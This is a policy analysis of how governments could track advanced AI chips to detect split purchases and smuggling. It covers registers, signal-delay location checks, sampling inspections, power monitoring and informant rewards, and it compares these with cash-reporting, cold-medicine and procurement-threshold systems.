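An inspector can meter a chip's power only after finding the chip, and the original sales record may not show where it is once the first buyer has resold it. Several proposals therefore call for tracking chips for as long as they are in use. A central register would list who holds each chip and where, signals sent over the internet would provide a check on its rough location, and inspectors would visit some of the sites.

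### How a register would work

Rahman credits Fist and Grunewald with a 2023 export-control proposal that would have owners of AI chips report whenever they acquire, transfer or decommission one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that each register entry contain the chip's serial number or another unique identifier, the company that bought the chip, and the site or country where it operates. The outline below shows how an entry would change.

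| Event | Who reports it | What changes in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip designer or its manufacturer | A new serial number appears |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer, separately | The holder |
| Installation or move | The holder | The site |
| Scrapping | The holder, with proof | The entry closes |

Because both sides report a sale, officials can see when a seller records one that no buyer has confirmed. The totals also have to balance at all times:

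chips made = chips at declared sites + chips in stock or transit + chips scrapped + chips missing.

With a register, officials can add up chips by building as well as by buyer, whoever sold them and whatever names the buyers used. In the earlier example, three companies with one hidden owner each buy 1,000 H100s from a different distributor. If all three declare the same address, officials can see the total of 3,000 even if nobody has linked the companies to their owner. If the companies declare three addresses but secretly bring the chips together at one of them, 2,000 chips will be missing from their declared sites, which an inspection could reveal.

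The buyer is much less likely to be caught if the chips stay at three addresses under three nominee owners. Every register entry is then accurate except for the hidden owner, the totals balance, and officials still have to find the link between the companies. Rahman considers a register especially effective against training on scattered hardware, because such training is less efficient and therefore requires more chips. A register makes it harder to gather that many unregistered chips, but it does not expose chips that nominees have registered.

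Scrapping is another weak point, since an owner could report working chips as destroyed and move them elsewhere. Hardware fails often enough to make this plausible. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, it had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 1,000 chips running for a year would have

(1,000 × 8,760) ÷ 50,000 ≈ 175 failures.

Many failures end in a repair rather than a dead chip, but an owner of 100,000 chips who falsely claimed to have scrapped an extra 2 percent, or 2,000 chips, might not stand out. That is more than twice the 758 H100s that fit under the November 2026 threshold. To check such a claim, officials would need to see the dead chips or have owners return them.

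### Chips already sold

A register that starts with new chips would miss chips already in use. A government could order owners to declare their existing chips, then compare the total with the number designers have shipped. The difference would show how many chips are unaccounted for but not who has them, and it would be large from the start. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024 alone.

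The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies search for existing chips, using supply-chain records, compulsory declarations, power monitoring, inspections and informants. Finding existing chips is a much bigger task than recording new ones as they leave a few factories.

Older chips would be enough for some of the hidden training runs that Rahman models. The cheapest run at the EU's threshold uses 544 Nvidia GH200s, an H100 variant with more memory, spread over 34 sites with 16 chips each. The run that matches Llama 3.1 405B uses 31,250 A100s over 625 sites with 50 chips each. Developers can also mix types of hardware in one run, so someone with registered new chips could add unregistered old ones to get past a threshold. Rahman expects the gap to last for the useful life of the chips now in service.

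### Checking location by signal delay

A register records where an owner claims a chip is, so officials need an independent check. Satellite positioning is a poor choice because, according to IAPS, equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal, and real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Methods that use nearby phone masts or wifi are also easy to manipulate and usually require an added antenna.

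IAPS instead favours measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Since the chip can't know the number in advance, it can't answer early, and the reply can't travel faster than light. The landmark therefore knows that

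distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip is then at most

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

away by fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit is 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland.

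A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the fibre limit is 3,000 kilometres, so the chip could be a smuggled one in China or a legitimate one in Malaysia on a congested network. Cables also rarely run in a straight line, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. These delays all make a chip look further away than it is. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip must lie within every landmark's limit.

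A verifier can locate a chip more precisely by estimating distance from typical internet delays, but this makes cheating possible. IAPS warns about dark fibre, private cable with little of the congestion and rerouting of the public internet. If a verifier assumes that signals usually travel 100 kilometres per millisecond, it would place a chip whose reply takes 15 milliseconds round trip 750 kilometres away. Over a direct private line, the chip could be 1,500 kilometres away. The physical limit on signal speed still holds on a private line, so it would be a more reliable basis for ruling out a country than the estimate.

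Published accuracy figures vary widely. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports legislation on chip tracking, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (roughly 100 kilometres) and predicts nearly perfect identification of countries. Half the errors would be larger than the median, though, so chips near a border would be harder to place. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

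None of these figures is good enough to determine whether three companies' chips are in one building or in three across a city. Location checks also can't show who is renting a chip, so they are better suited to finding smuggled chips than split purchases. They could, however, expose a buyer who declared sites in several countries and then brought the chips together in one country. IAPS also suggests looking for large concentrations of active chips within a region. Any area with several ordinary data centres would also have a large concentration, so officials could at most use this to decide where to look.

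The method works only if the chip's key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a machine near the landmark and have that machine answer for a chip on another continent. Tee and Happel write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access could potentially do this. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. Identification would be much harder with a register of hundreds of thousands of chips, because many more of them could resemble one another.

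Rahman expects that the authorities would be alerted if a large group of chips stopped responding. A lasting change in a chip's reply time might also mean that someone had moved it, though a new network route would cause the same change.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has already built location-checking software, which Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described in December 2025 as an optional update that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, now assesses location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

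Smugglers have no reason to install an optional tool. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies specialising in AI, outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment.

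Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, no list of covered chips and no penalty for refusing, according to Voltgrid News. The article also reports Nvidia's statement that only its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support attestation, the signed self-reporting that the tool relies on. This may be a limit of Nvidia's current software more than of older hardware, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s. The requirement covers cloud companies, so a front company that bought chips for its own use might not have to install the tool.

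The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion of chips. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that quotes the committee's text, explains that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a mechanism and could choose among several, including location signals and audits at the buyer's site. The mechanism would have to detect diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", so the department could satisfy the act without any location signals.

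The annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, now includes language from the act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December and that the House could vote that week. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the duty as location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.

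The act would be only a partial substitute for a register. The committee's text covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It leaves out chips that stay in the United States and, apparently, chips already installed abroad that never move again. It is also aimed at diversion to forbidden destinations, so a buyer who split an order among four companies in Malaysia and kept every chip there would pass a check of which country the chips are in.

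### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can't look at every chip, but a random sample can be surprisingly effective. If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check *n* chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of chips are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1 percent are missing, the chance falls to about 26 percent.

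| Checks | 5% missing | 1% missing | 0.1% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip is roughly three divided by the share of chips missing, whatever the size of the register. A fixed number of missing chips is still easier to hide in a large register, because it makes up a smaller share. Inspectors need about 390 checks if 758 chips are missing out of 100,000, but nearly 4,000 if 758 are missing out of a million.

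**Clustering.** The formula assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently from the whole register. In practice they would check many chips at each site they visit. Suppose 100 sites have 1,000 registered chips each, and 1 percent of all the chips are missing. If inspectors visit three sites at random and check 100 chips at each, they have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing when every site is missing ten. But if one site is empty and the others have all their chips, the chance is only 3 percent, because the inspectors have to pick the empty site.

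Visiting all 100 sites and checking three chips at each would certainly find the empty one. The main burden would be the number of visits. BIS had only six export control officers for most of Asia in 2025, and at one visit a week each, they would need about four months. Inspectors could reduce the work by using location signals to identify sites where many chips don't respond.

**False presentation.** The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a missing chip when they check it. In the New York smuggling case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with the expected serial numbers. If inspectors mistake a share *d* of the missing chips for real ones, the chance of success becomes

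1 − (1 − f × (1 − d))ⁿ.

If 1 percent of chips are missing and the replicas fool inspectors nine times out of ten, the chance that 300 checks find at least one missing chip falls from 95 to 26 percent, the same as if only 0.1 percent were missing. If the replicas always work, no number of checks will help. Inspectors could avoid this by switching the machines on and having each chip sign a new number, which an empty case can't do. An owner might also move the same working chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors, who would then need to visit related sites at the same time or record which chips had already signed.

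Advance notice makes both kinds of cheating easier. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act describes audits as "periodic" and doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rahman recommends short-notice "challenge inspections" and cites the nuclear inspections the United States and Russia carried out on each other from 2011. For a split training run, Rahman would coordinate inspections across the whole suspected network, because newer training methods can continue after losing individual sites.

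Inspectors can also find evidence that a register can't provide, such as the same technician's name, software or network address at three sites that the buyers' paperwork doesn't connect. They therefore have some chance of exposing a split purchase even when every chip is where it should be.

### Power, heat and satellite images

Some data centres are too large to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and substations, and a power company knows how much electricity it delivers. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so a site that is hard to find by its power use is also hard to find with a thermal camera.

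The power figures in the table are based on about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip H100 server, before cooling. The table compares them with the average electricity use of American homes, about 1.2 kilowatts each.

| H100s at one site | Power | Equivalent number of homes |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 125 MW | 104,000 |
| 2,100 | 2.6 MW | 2,200 |
| 758 | 0.95 MW | 790 |
| 16 | 20 kW | 17 |

Rahman concludes that heat and power monitoring would fail against sites below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s use about 20 kilowatts, as do many ordinary businesses. BIS tells chip sellers to take extra care with data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which is enough for about 8,000 H100s. Between those sizes, there is no established cut-off for what monitoring can detect. Much depends on the surroundings, since a one-megawatt load would be conspicuous in a row of houses but not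 in an industrial estate.

Larger purchases can also go unnoticed in legitimate buildings, since several hundred chips in a rented part of a big data centre barely affect its total load and don't change how it looks from above. Physical signs are therefore most useful against a buyer who splits a purchase on paper but installs thousands of chips together in a new building, because the site would be too large for any one company's declared purchase.

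### Informants

Rahman argues that a single data centre could in principle run with a small team, whereas splitting the hardware among hundreds of sites would require a substantial workforce to buy, install and repair it, and any of those people might report the operation. Schemes that reward such reports also work for chips already in use, while location software may not.

Rahman takes as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. On those terms, someone whose information led to a penalty like the $140 million export settlement of July 2025 would receive between $14 million and $42 million, a strong incentive for an employee who would otherwise risk their career by speaking up.

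The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme at BIS for violations of chip export controls, with financial rewards and anonymous reporting. Members of both parties introduced it in both chambers of Congress in 2025. When Rahman's paper appeared in May 2026, the Senate had passed the bill, but it was not yet law. The bill covers only export violations, so it wouldn't reward someone who reported an unauthorised training run on legally purchased chips. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for such reports.

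There may be far fewer useful informants than workers. An electrician who installs two servers in an office has no particular reason to suspect a crime, and an organiser could hire different contractors for each site. The people most likely to understand the scheme handle the money, coordinate purchases or run the training software, and a scheme with more sites may not need many more of them. Rewards would also have less effect in a country whose government was running the project, since informants there might face prison and have no safe way to claim the money.

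### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work against private groups and against governments, assuming each has been put into practice. The last column shows the burden on everyone else.

| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
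| Memory limit on unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The grades are one author's judgements, and the paper doesn't define them or test the measures. The reasoning behind some of them is easier to assess. Rahman calculates, for example, that cutting each site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second would raise the hardware cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. That supports a high rating against private groups. But the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second, so a cap that low would hurt almost everyone, and a government could exempt its own project.

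The high rating for a register depends on wide coverage. Rahman says a sufficiently high share of AI chips would need to have location checks from the time of manufacture, which will not happen for years. Until then, "medium" might be a fairer grade even against private groups, at least those able to buy second-hand chips.

Rahman concludes that combining registers, informants, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would let governance continue "without loopholes". The ratings don't support that, since none of the six measures scores above medium against a state. Combining them would still help if they failed for different reasons. For example, an owner who fakes a location signal has to fool a visiting inspector some other way, and neither deception stops an employee from informing.

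### Cost, privacy and security

The chip industry's first objection is that tracking may not work. In March 2026, the trade association SIA called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his account, which MIT Technology Review first reported. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later is better evidence that at least some form of tracking is practical, but does not show that the software can withstand an owner trying to deceive it.

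The direct cost of location checks looks small. IAPS estimated that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. It also quotes a former Intel engineer who thought the necessary firmware update would not be much work. These figures exclude the larger expense of investigating chips that return suspicious results or fail to respond.

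Honest buyers would face delays. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November export rule. He was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. Tracking could therefore reduce the burden on these customers if officials accepted it in place of other checks, but would otherwise add to it. IAPS similarly argues that better tracking could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries.

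In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips should not have kill switches or backdoors because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that timing a signal gives nobody hidden access to a chip, and that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring kill switches.

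That answers the objection to the present bill, but some supporters of tracking want to go further. IAPS discusses disabling or slowing chips that can't prove their location. Foster plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate. Rahman describes a version in which the licence expires unless the authorities renew it. He also describes a mechanism that would let chips exchange data at high speed only within an approved group, and writes that it would block training across scattered sites. This seems doubtful, because the new training methods work over ordinary broadband, so a limit on fast connections would not affect them.

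Location checks alone reveal fairly little about a company. IAPS describes them as a way for owners to prove roughly where their chips are without letting the regulator monitor the chips at will. A register is more sensitive because it would show how much hardware each developer had and where, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. A government could publish nothing and restrict access, but a single theft of the data would expose the whole industry. Storing only the total for each site would make the data less valuable to a thief, but inspectors would lose the serial numbers they need to tell whether an owner has shown them the same chips twice.

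## How well similar reporting systems catch splitting in other fields

The evidence on split chip purchases comes from proposals, simulations and smuggling cases, and none of it shows how often a working system would catch these purchases. Banks, pharmacies and public purchasing offices have dealt with splitting for years, under rules that also depend on the amount involved, and auditors and economists have measured some of the results.

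### Cash reports

US financial firms filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Banks file currency reports automatically but use their judgement in filing suspicious activity reports, which generally apply to amounts of $5,000 or more, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

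Since 1987, banks have had to add up a day's cash transactions both by the person who hands over the money and by the person or company it is for. Many of the firms interviewed for GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) called this one of their main difficulties. Some banks record who makes each deposit of $500 or more, but three large banks do so only above $10,000. Those three would probably miss a courier who made several smaller deposits into different customers' accounts.

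Banks can also combine too much activity in one report. One large bank described reports with more than 750 parties, and investigators complained that large combined reports can group unrelated people together. In 2023, agencies opened 52 percent of the past decade's reports with more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3 percent of all reports from that decade. GAO warns that the difference may arise only because reports with more names match more searches.

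Investigators leave most currency reports unopened. Of the 167 million that firms filed from 2014 to 2023, agencies opened 5.4 percent through FinCEN's search portal. That figure understates how much agencies use the reports, because several copy the data into their own systems, where about 61 million of the 64 million searches in fiscal 2025 took place. GAO counted both routes for 2023 and found that agencies opened fewer than 3 percent of the decade's reports that year.

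Yet an estimated 91 percent of agencies told GAO that the reports were important to their work. The likely explanation is that investigators mainly use them to look up people they already suspect. The tax agency's criminal investigators searched bank filings in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with a filing, according to the IRS (2026). FinCEN adds that 89.3 percent of those began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2 percent with a currency report. This means that only about

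11.7% × 9.2% ≈ 1.1%

of investigations began with a currency report. Since firms file more than four times as many currency reports, a single suspicious activity report was roughly 40 times as likely to start a case.

Investigators would probably use a record of chip sales in a similar way. The record would seldom expose a split purchase by itself, but an investigator who had found one front company could search the record for others with the same owner or address. A case would be more likely to start with a seller reporting something odd, such as an estate agency ordering servers.

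Automatic reports may also help by changing how criminals behave. Many officials told GAO that criminals split their deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule, and that the splitting itself draws attention. Firms flagged this practice, called structuring, more than 900,000 times a year from 2019 to 2023. Nobody knows how many of those flags were correct or how many customers split deposits undetected, so the system's overall detection rate can't be calculated. Only an estimated 13 percent of agencies track how they use currency reports.

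Competitors rarely seem to share suspicions about customers, even when the law protects them for doing so. More than 7,200 institutions have registered for the US programme that lets banks share suspicions with one another. In fiscal 2025, about 1,690 institutions mentioned the programme in some 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4 percent of all such reports. Banks may share information without mentioning the programme, so these figures are a minimum, but they suggest that legal protection alone would not get cloud companies or chip distributors to compare customer information routinely.

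A higher threshold would reduce the number of unused reports. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023. At that level, firms would have filed at least 90 percent fewer currency reports each year since 2014. But investigators would lose some useful records. In nearly half of the investigations that the tax agency opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a currency report under $20,000.

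The Treasury is also considering whether to take account of how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS. A similar allowance would give chip sellers more time to check new buyers, but it would favour established dealers such as Earthmade.

### What investigators found behind the pattern

Detecting a split is different from detecting the crime that the rule is meant to expose. The clearest evidence comes from *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the tax agency. Auditors randomly sampled investigations from fiscal 2012 to 2014 in which the government had seized money mainly for structuring, under a civil process that requires no conviction.

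The auditors could establish where the money came from in 278 investigations. In 252 of these, or 91 percent, they found no sign of an illegal source or any illegal activity besides the structuring, though agents identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. Adding those 21 to the other 26 investigations gives 47 of 278, or 17 percent, in which the structuring pattern led investigators to another offence.

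Many of the owners had still split their transactions on purpose. The auditors read records of 229 interviews, and in 141 of them (62 percent) the owner knew that large cash transactions required a form and admitted deliberately staying under $10,000. In 54 interviews, the owner gave what the auditors considered a reasonable explanation for staying under $10,000, such as an insurance policy that limited cash. Only 39 owners said outright that they wanted to hide their transactions from the government, though others may have had the same motive.

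Agents had relied mostly on the pattern of transactions. Of 235 case files, 89 percent listed cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86 percent listed transactions on consecutive days. The aggregation rule had worked in 37 percent of the files, where the bank added up a customer's smaller same-day transactions and reported them, generally without the customer realising. But 29 percent of the files also included single transactions above $10,000, which someone trying to avoid reports would not normally make.

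The agents usually interviewed owners only after seizing their money. In 43 of the 54 interviews where the owner gave a reasonable explanation, the auditors found no evidence that the agent had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners got a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a deadline, so the courts hardly tested the evidence. The government kept $17.1 million from the 231 cases that involved neither illegally sourced money nor a tax violation.

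The tax agency had stopped pursuing such cases in October 2014, barring exceptional circumstances. Structuring investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year. The agency replied that structuring is illegal whatever the source of the money, but that doesn't help a regulator who wants to find dangerous activity. A company that kept its chip orders small to avoid paperwork would trigger the same test as one hiding a large training run.

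The sample covers only investigations that ended in a seizure, so it can't show how much structuring agents missed.

### Cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold medicines, is the main ingredient in the methamphetamine that small American labs make. A 2006 federal law limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month, however many purchases they made. Shops had to check customers' identity and keep a log.

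Some states then linked the shops' logs electronically. According to GAO's *Domestic Meth Labs* (2013), 19 states had systems by December 2012 that checked a central database during each sale and sent the shop an alert to refuse any sale that would exceed the limit. Seventeen of those states used the same system, which the medicine's manufacturers paid for.

Such a system has one register, identified buyers and a running total across sellers, which is much of what researchers want for chips. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), the summary of the same study, reports that the system enforced the limit on individuals but did not reduce the number of labs. Producers recruited groups of people who each bought the legal amount and handed it over, a practice known as smurfing. A GAO official said in an interview that boxes costing $7 or less could be resold for $30 to $100.

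The Tennessee Comptroller (2013) reports that Tennessee and other states adopted electronic tracking to address smurfing. However, the system added up purchases by person, so it could stop one person who visited ten shops but not a group who split the purchases among themselves. A chip rule that counts purchases by ultimate consignee has the same weakness, and better data on each consignee's purchases would not fix it.

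Nationally, police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine labs, dumpsites and similar finds in 2004. The number fell to about 7,000 in 2007, after the first sales restrictions, then rose to more than 15,000 in 2010. Officials attributed the rise to smurfing and to a new small-scale production method that needed less pseudoephedrine, so the study can't show how much of it was due to smurfing.

Oregon and Mississippi instead required a prescription, and the number of labs fell in both states. GAO concluded that the requirement appeared to have contributed to the declines. The evidence is better for Oregon, where GAO could run a statistical model, than for Mississippi, which had too little data. But labs remained uncommon throughout the western United States after the first sales restrictions, so Oregon's results may be partly due to regional factors. Mississippi's decline is more striking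 because the number of labs across the South had grown.

The number of labs police report is also a flawed measure. Tracking can help police find labs, so a state with good tracking might report more of them. In 2011, federal money for cleaning up labs ran out for several months, and police probably reported fewer labs as a result.

The prescription rule set no limit on quantity. It probably helped because every recruit would have needed a prescription, which is much harder to arrange than a trip to a shop. The nearest equivalent for chips is the part of the November 2026 rule that requires a licence for any quantity sent to five high-risk countries. Both rules make splitting pointless, but they also burden ordinary buyers. Overall demand for pseudoephedrine appeared to fall under the prescription rule, and GAO lacked the data to say how much the rule had hurt patients.

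Tracking was still useful to police who were investigating smurfing groups. As with currency reports, the records helped more once investigators had a suspect.

### Bunching below a threshold in public contracts

If many buyers try to stay under a threshold, their purchases tend to pile up just below it and leave a gap just above. Economists call this bunching and have studied it in public procurement, where officials often face stricter purchasing rules above a certain contract value.

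Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, examined national contracts in Colombia from 2018 to March 2024. Two thresholds in contract value determine which of three kinds of auction a public body must use, and the auctions get more complicated as the value rises. The public body estimates the value itself, so it can easily stay under a threshold.

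Contracts bunched strongly below both thresholds. The thresholds vary with a public body's budget. In 2019, the threshold was about $7,100 for bodies in the lowest budget category and about $11,000 for those in the next. Among similar bodies on either side of a budget line, the bunching followed the threshold rather than a generally popular price, so an innocent cause such as a preference for round numbers could not fully explain it.

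A public body can stay under a threshold by reducing one contract's value or by dividing the contract into several. Reducing the value leaves the number of contracts unchanged and mostly affects contracts that would have been slightly above the threshold. Dividing a contract creates more contracts, and the original can be far above the threshold. Ivars and Olave Cruz found that officials mainly reduced values at the lower threshold, whereas splitting seemed more common at the higher one. They also looked directly for splits by searching for contracts from the same public body with similar types, dates, values and durations.

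A customer that wants 800 H100s could settle for 750, just under the 12 million TPP threshold, or get 400 through each of two companies. Only the second option evades the rule, but both of its orders would be well below the threshold. Bunching just under the threshold could therefore consist largely of honest buyers, while splitters went unnoticed with smaller orders.

Bunching also doesn't prove harm. Around the lower threshold in Colombia, Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no bad effects on the contracts. Results in other countries were worse. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) found bunching below thresholds that a reform had newly created. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that the manipulation tripled the chance that an anonymous firm would win a contract just below the threshold. An official looking for hidden owners would therefore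 have had good reason to start with those contracts.

Tas (2019), in *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement*, applied a statistical test to individual purchasing authorities in the European Union and found that 10 to 13 percent had a high probability of bunching contracts below the threshold. Those contracts cost 18 to 28 percent more on average. The test requires many purchases by the same buyer, so it would not work on a front company, which may make only one.

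For chips, analysts would have to pool many buyers, and there may be too few large orders. Suppose that sales before the rule suggest 25 orders a year just below the threshold, and sellers then report 40. Chance alone would produce that many less than 1 percent of the time, so analysts could be fairly confident that the rule had changed some buyers' behaviour, but they still wouldn't know which 15 or so orders it had affected. In a market a fifth of the size, orders would rise from 5 to 8, and chance alone would produce 8 or more about 13 percent of the time.

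The rule's publication on 19 November 2026 gives analysts a useful date for a before-and-after comparison, provided somebody collects sales records from both periods.

### False alarms when few buyers are guilty

A test that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if few buyers split their purchases. Suppose a regulator screens 20,000 buyers, of whom 20 have split a purchase. The test catches 90 percent of the guilty buyers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the innocent ones:

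guilty buyers flagged = 20 × 0.90 = 18

innocent buyers flagged = 19,980 × 0.02 ≈ 400.

The regulator has about 418 buyers to investigate, and only 18 of them, or 4.3 percent, are guilty. If each investigation took one person two weeks, a team of six would need more than two and a half years to finish.

These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for split chip purchases. But a 2 percent false-alarm rate isn't especially pessimistic. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier for recognising training had a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent on an easier problem, where the data came from the chips.

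The table shows how the result changes if the regulator improves one thing at a time.

| Change | Guilty buyers flagged | Innocent buyers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 400 | 4% |
| The test catches every guilty buyer | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.2% | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| The regulator screens only 500 buyers, including all 20 guilty ones | 18 | 10 | 65% |
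| A second, independent test with the same rates checks everyone flagged | 16 | 8 | 67% |

Catching more of the guilty buyers hardly helps, because the false alarms come from the 19,980 innocent buyers. Screening fewer buyers helps a great deal, which favors a high threshold. But a split purchase consists of small orders, so a regulator can't ignore small buyers. Lowering the threshold to catch those orders raises the number of buyers screened from 500 to 20,000.

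A second test is more promising if it uses a different kind of evidence. For example, the regulator might first look for shared addresses and then check who paid, because two address checks would tend to flag the same innocent buyers. But even with independent tests, the regulator would miss about four of the 20 guilty buyers instead of two.

The regulator's task is easier if it only has to find one company in each scheme. If the 20 guilty buyers belong to five schemes of four companies each, finding any one of the four might lead investigators to the others through bank records or shared staff. The regulator could then use a stricter test with fewer false alarms, even if that test missed half of the guilty companies. If each company's chance of being caught were independent of the others', the test would still catch at least one company in about 94 percent of schemes (1 − 0.5⁴), but companies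 in the same scheme may well pass or fail together.

### How chips differ

Chip monitoring has some advantages over these older systems. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, whereas a few companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. A government could start with those companies' records and follow each shipment from there. Manufacturers also pay for the shared pseudoephedrine register, which is a precedent for funding a chip register the same way.

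High chip prices make careful checks affordable. At $50,000 per chip, the price in one reported smuggling deal, 758 H100s cost about $38 million. Spending $10,000 to investigate that buyer would add less than 0.03 percent to the cost of the order, but it would cost about as much as the smallest cash deposit that a bank has to report. Large chip orders also take much longer than a pharmacy sale, so an official might have time to check the buyer before the chips ship.

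The same prices allow an evader to spend more on avoiding detection. A smurf who might have made less than $100 on a box of medicine had little reason to prepare a convincing story, but the organiser of a $38 million purchase can pay for lawyers, offices and company directors who know how to answer questions.

Serial numbers are probably the biggest advantage chip tracking has over these systems. Once a meth producer has used a box of cold medicine, an inspector can't go back and count it, and banks don't normally record which banknotes a customer deposits. A chip stays in use for years and has its own serial number, so an official who missed the original split has more chances to find it. But a printed number can be faked, as happened with the dummy servers in the New York case.

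State-backed buyers are much harder to catch and punish than most of the people the older systems dealt with. GAO describes operators of small drug labs as usually having low incomes and making drugs for their own use. The owners in the tax inspector's audit were mostly ordinary businesses that kept their money in American banks, where agents could seize it. A government can give its front companies real staff and genuine documents, and it can refuse to extradite anyone. Detecting such a purchase might still let officials stop later shipments, but the threat of prison would deter few of the people involved.

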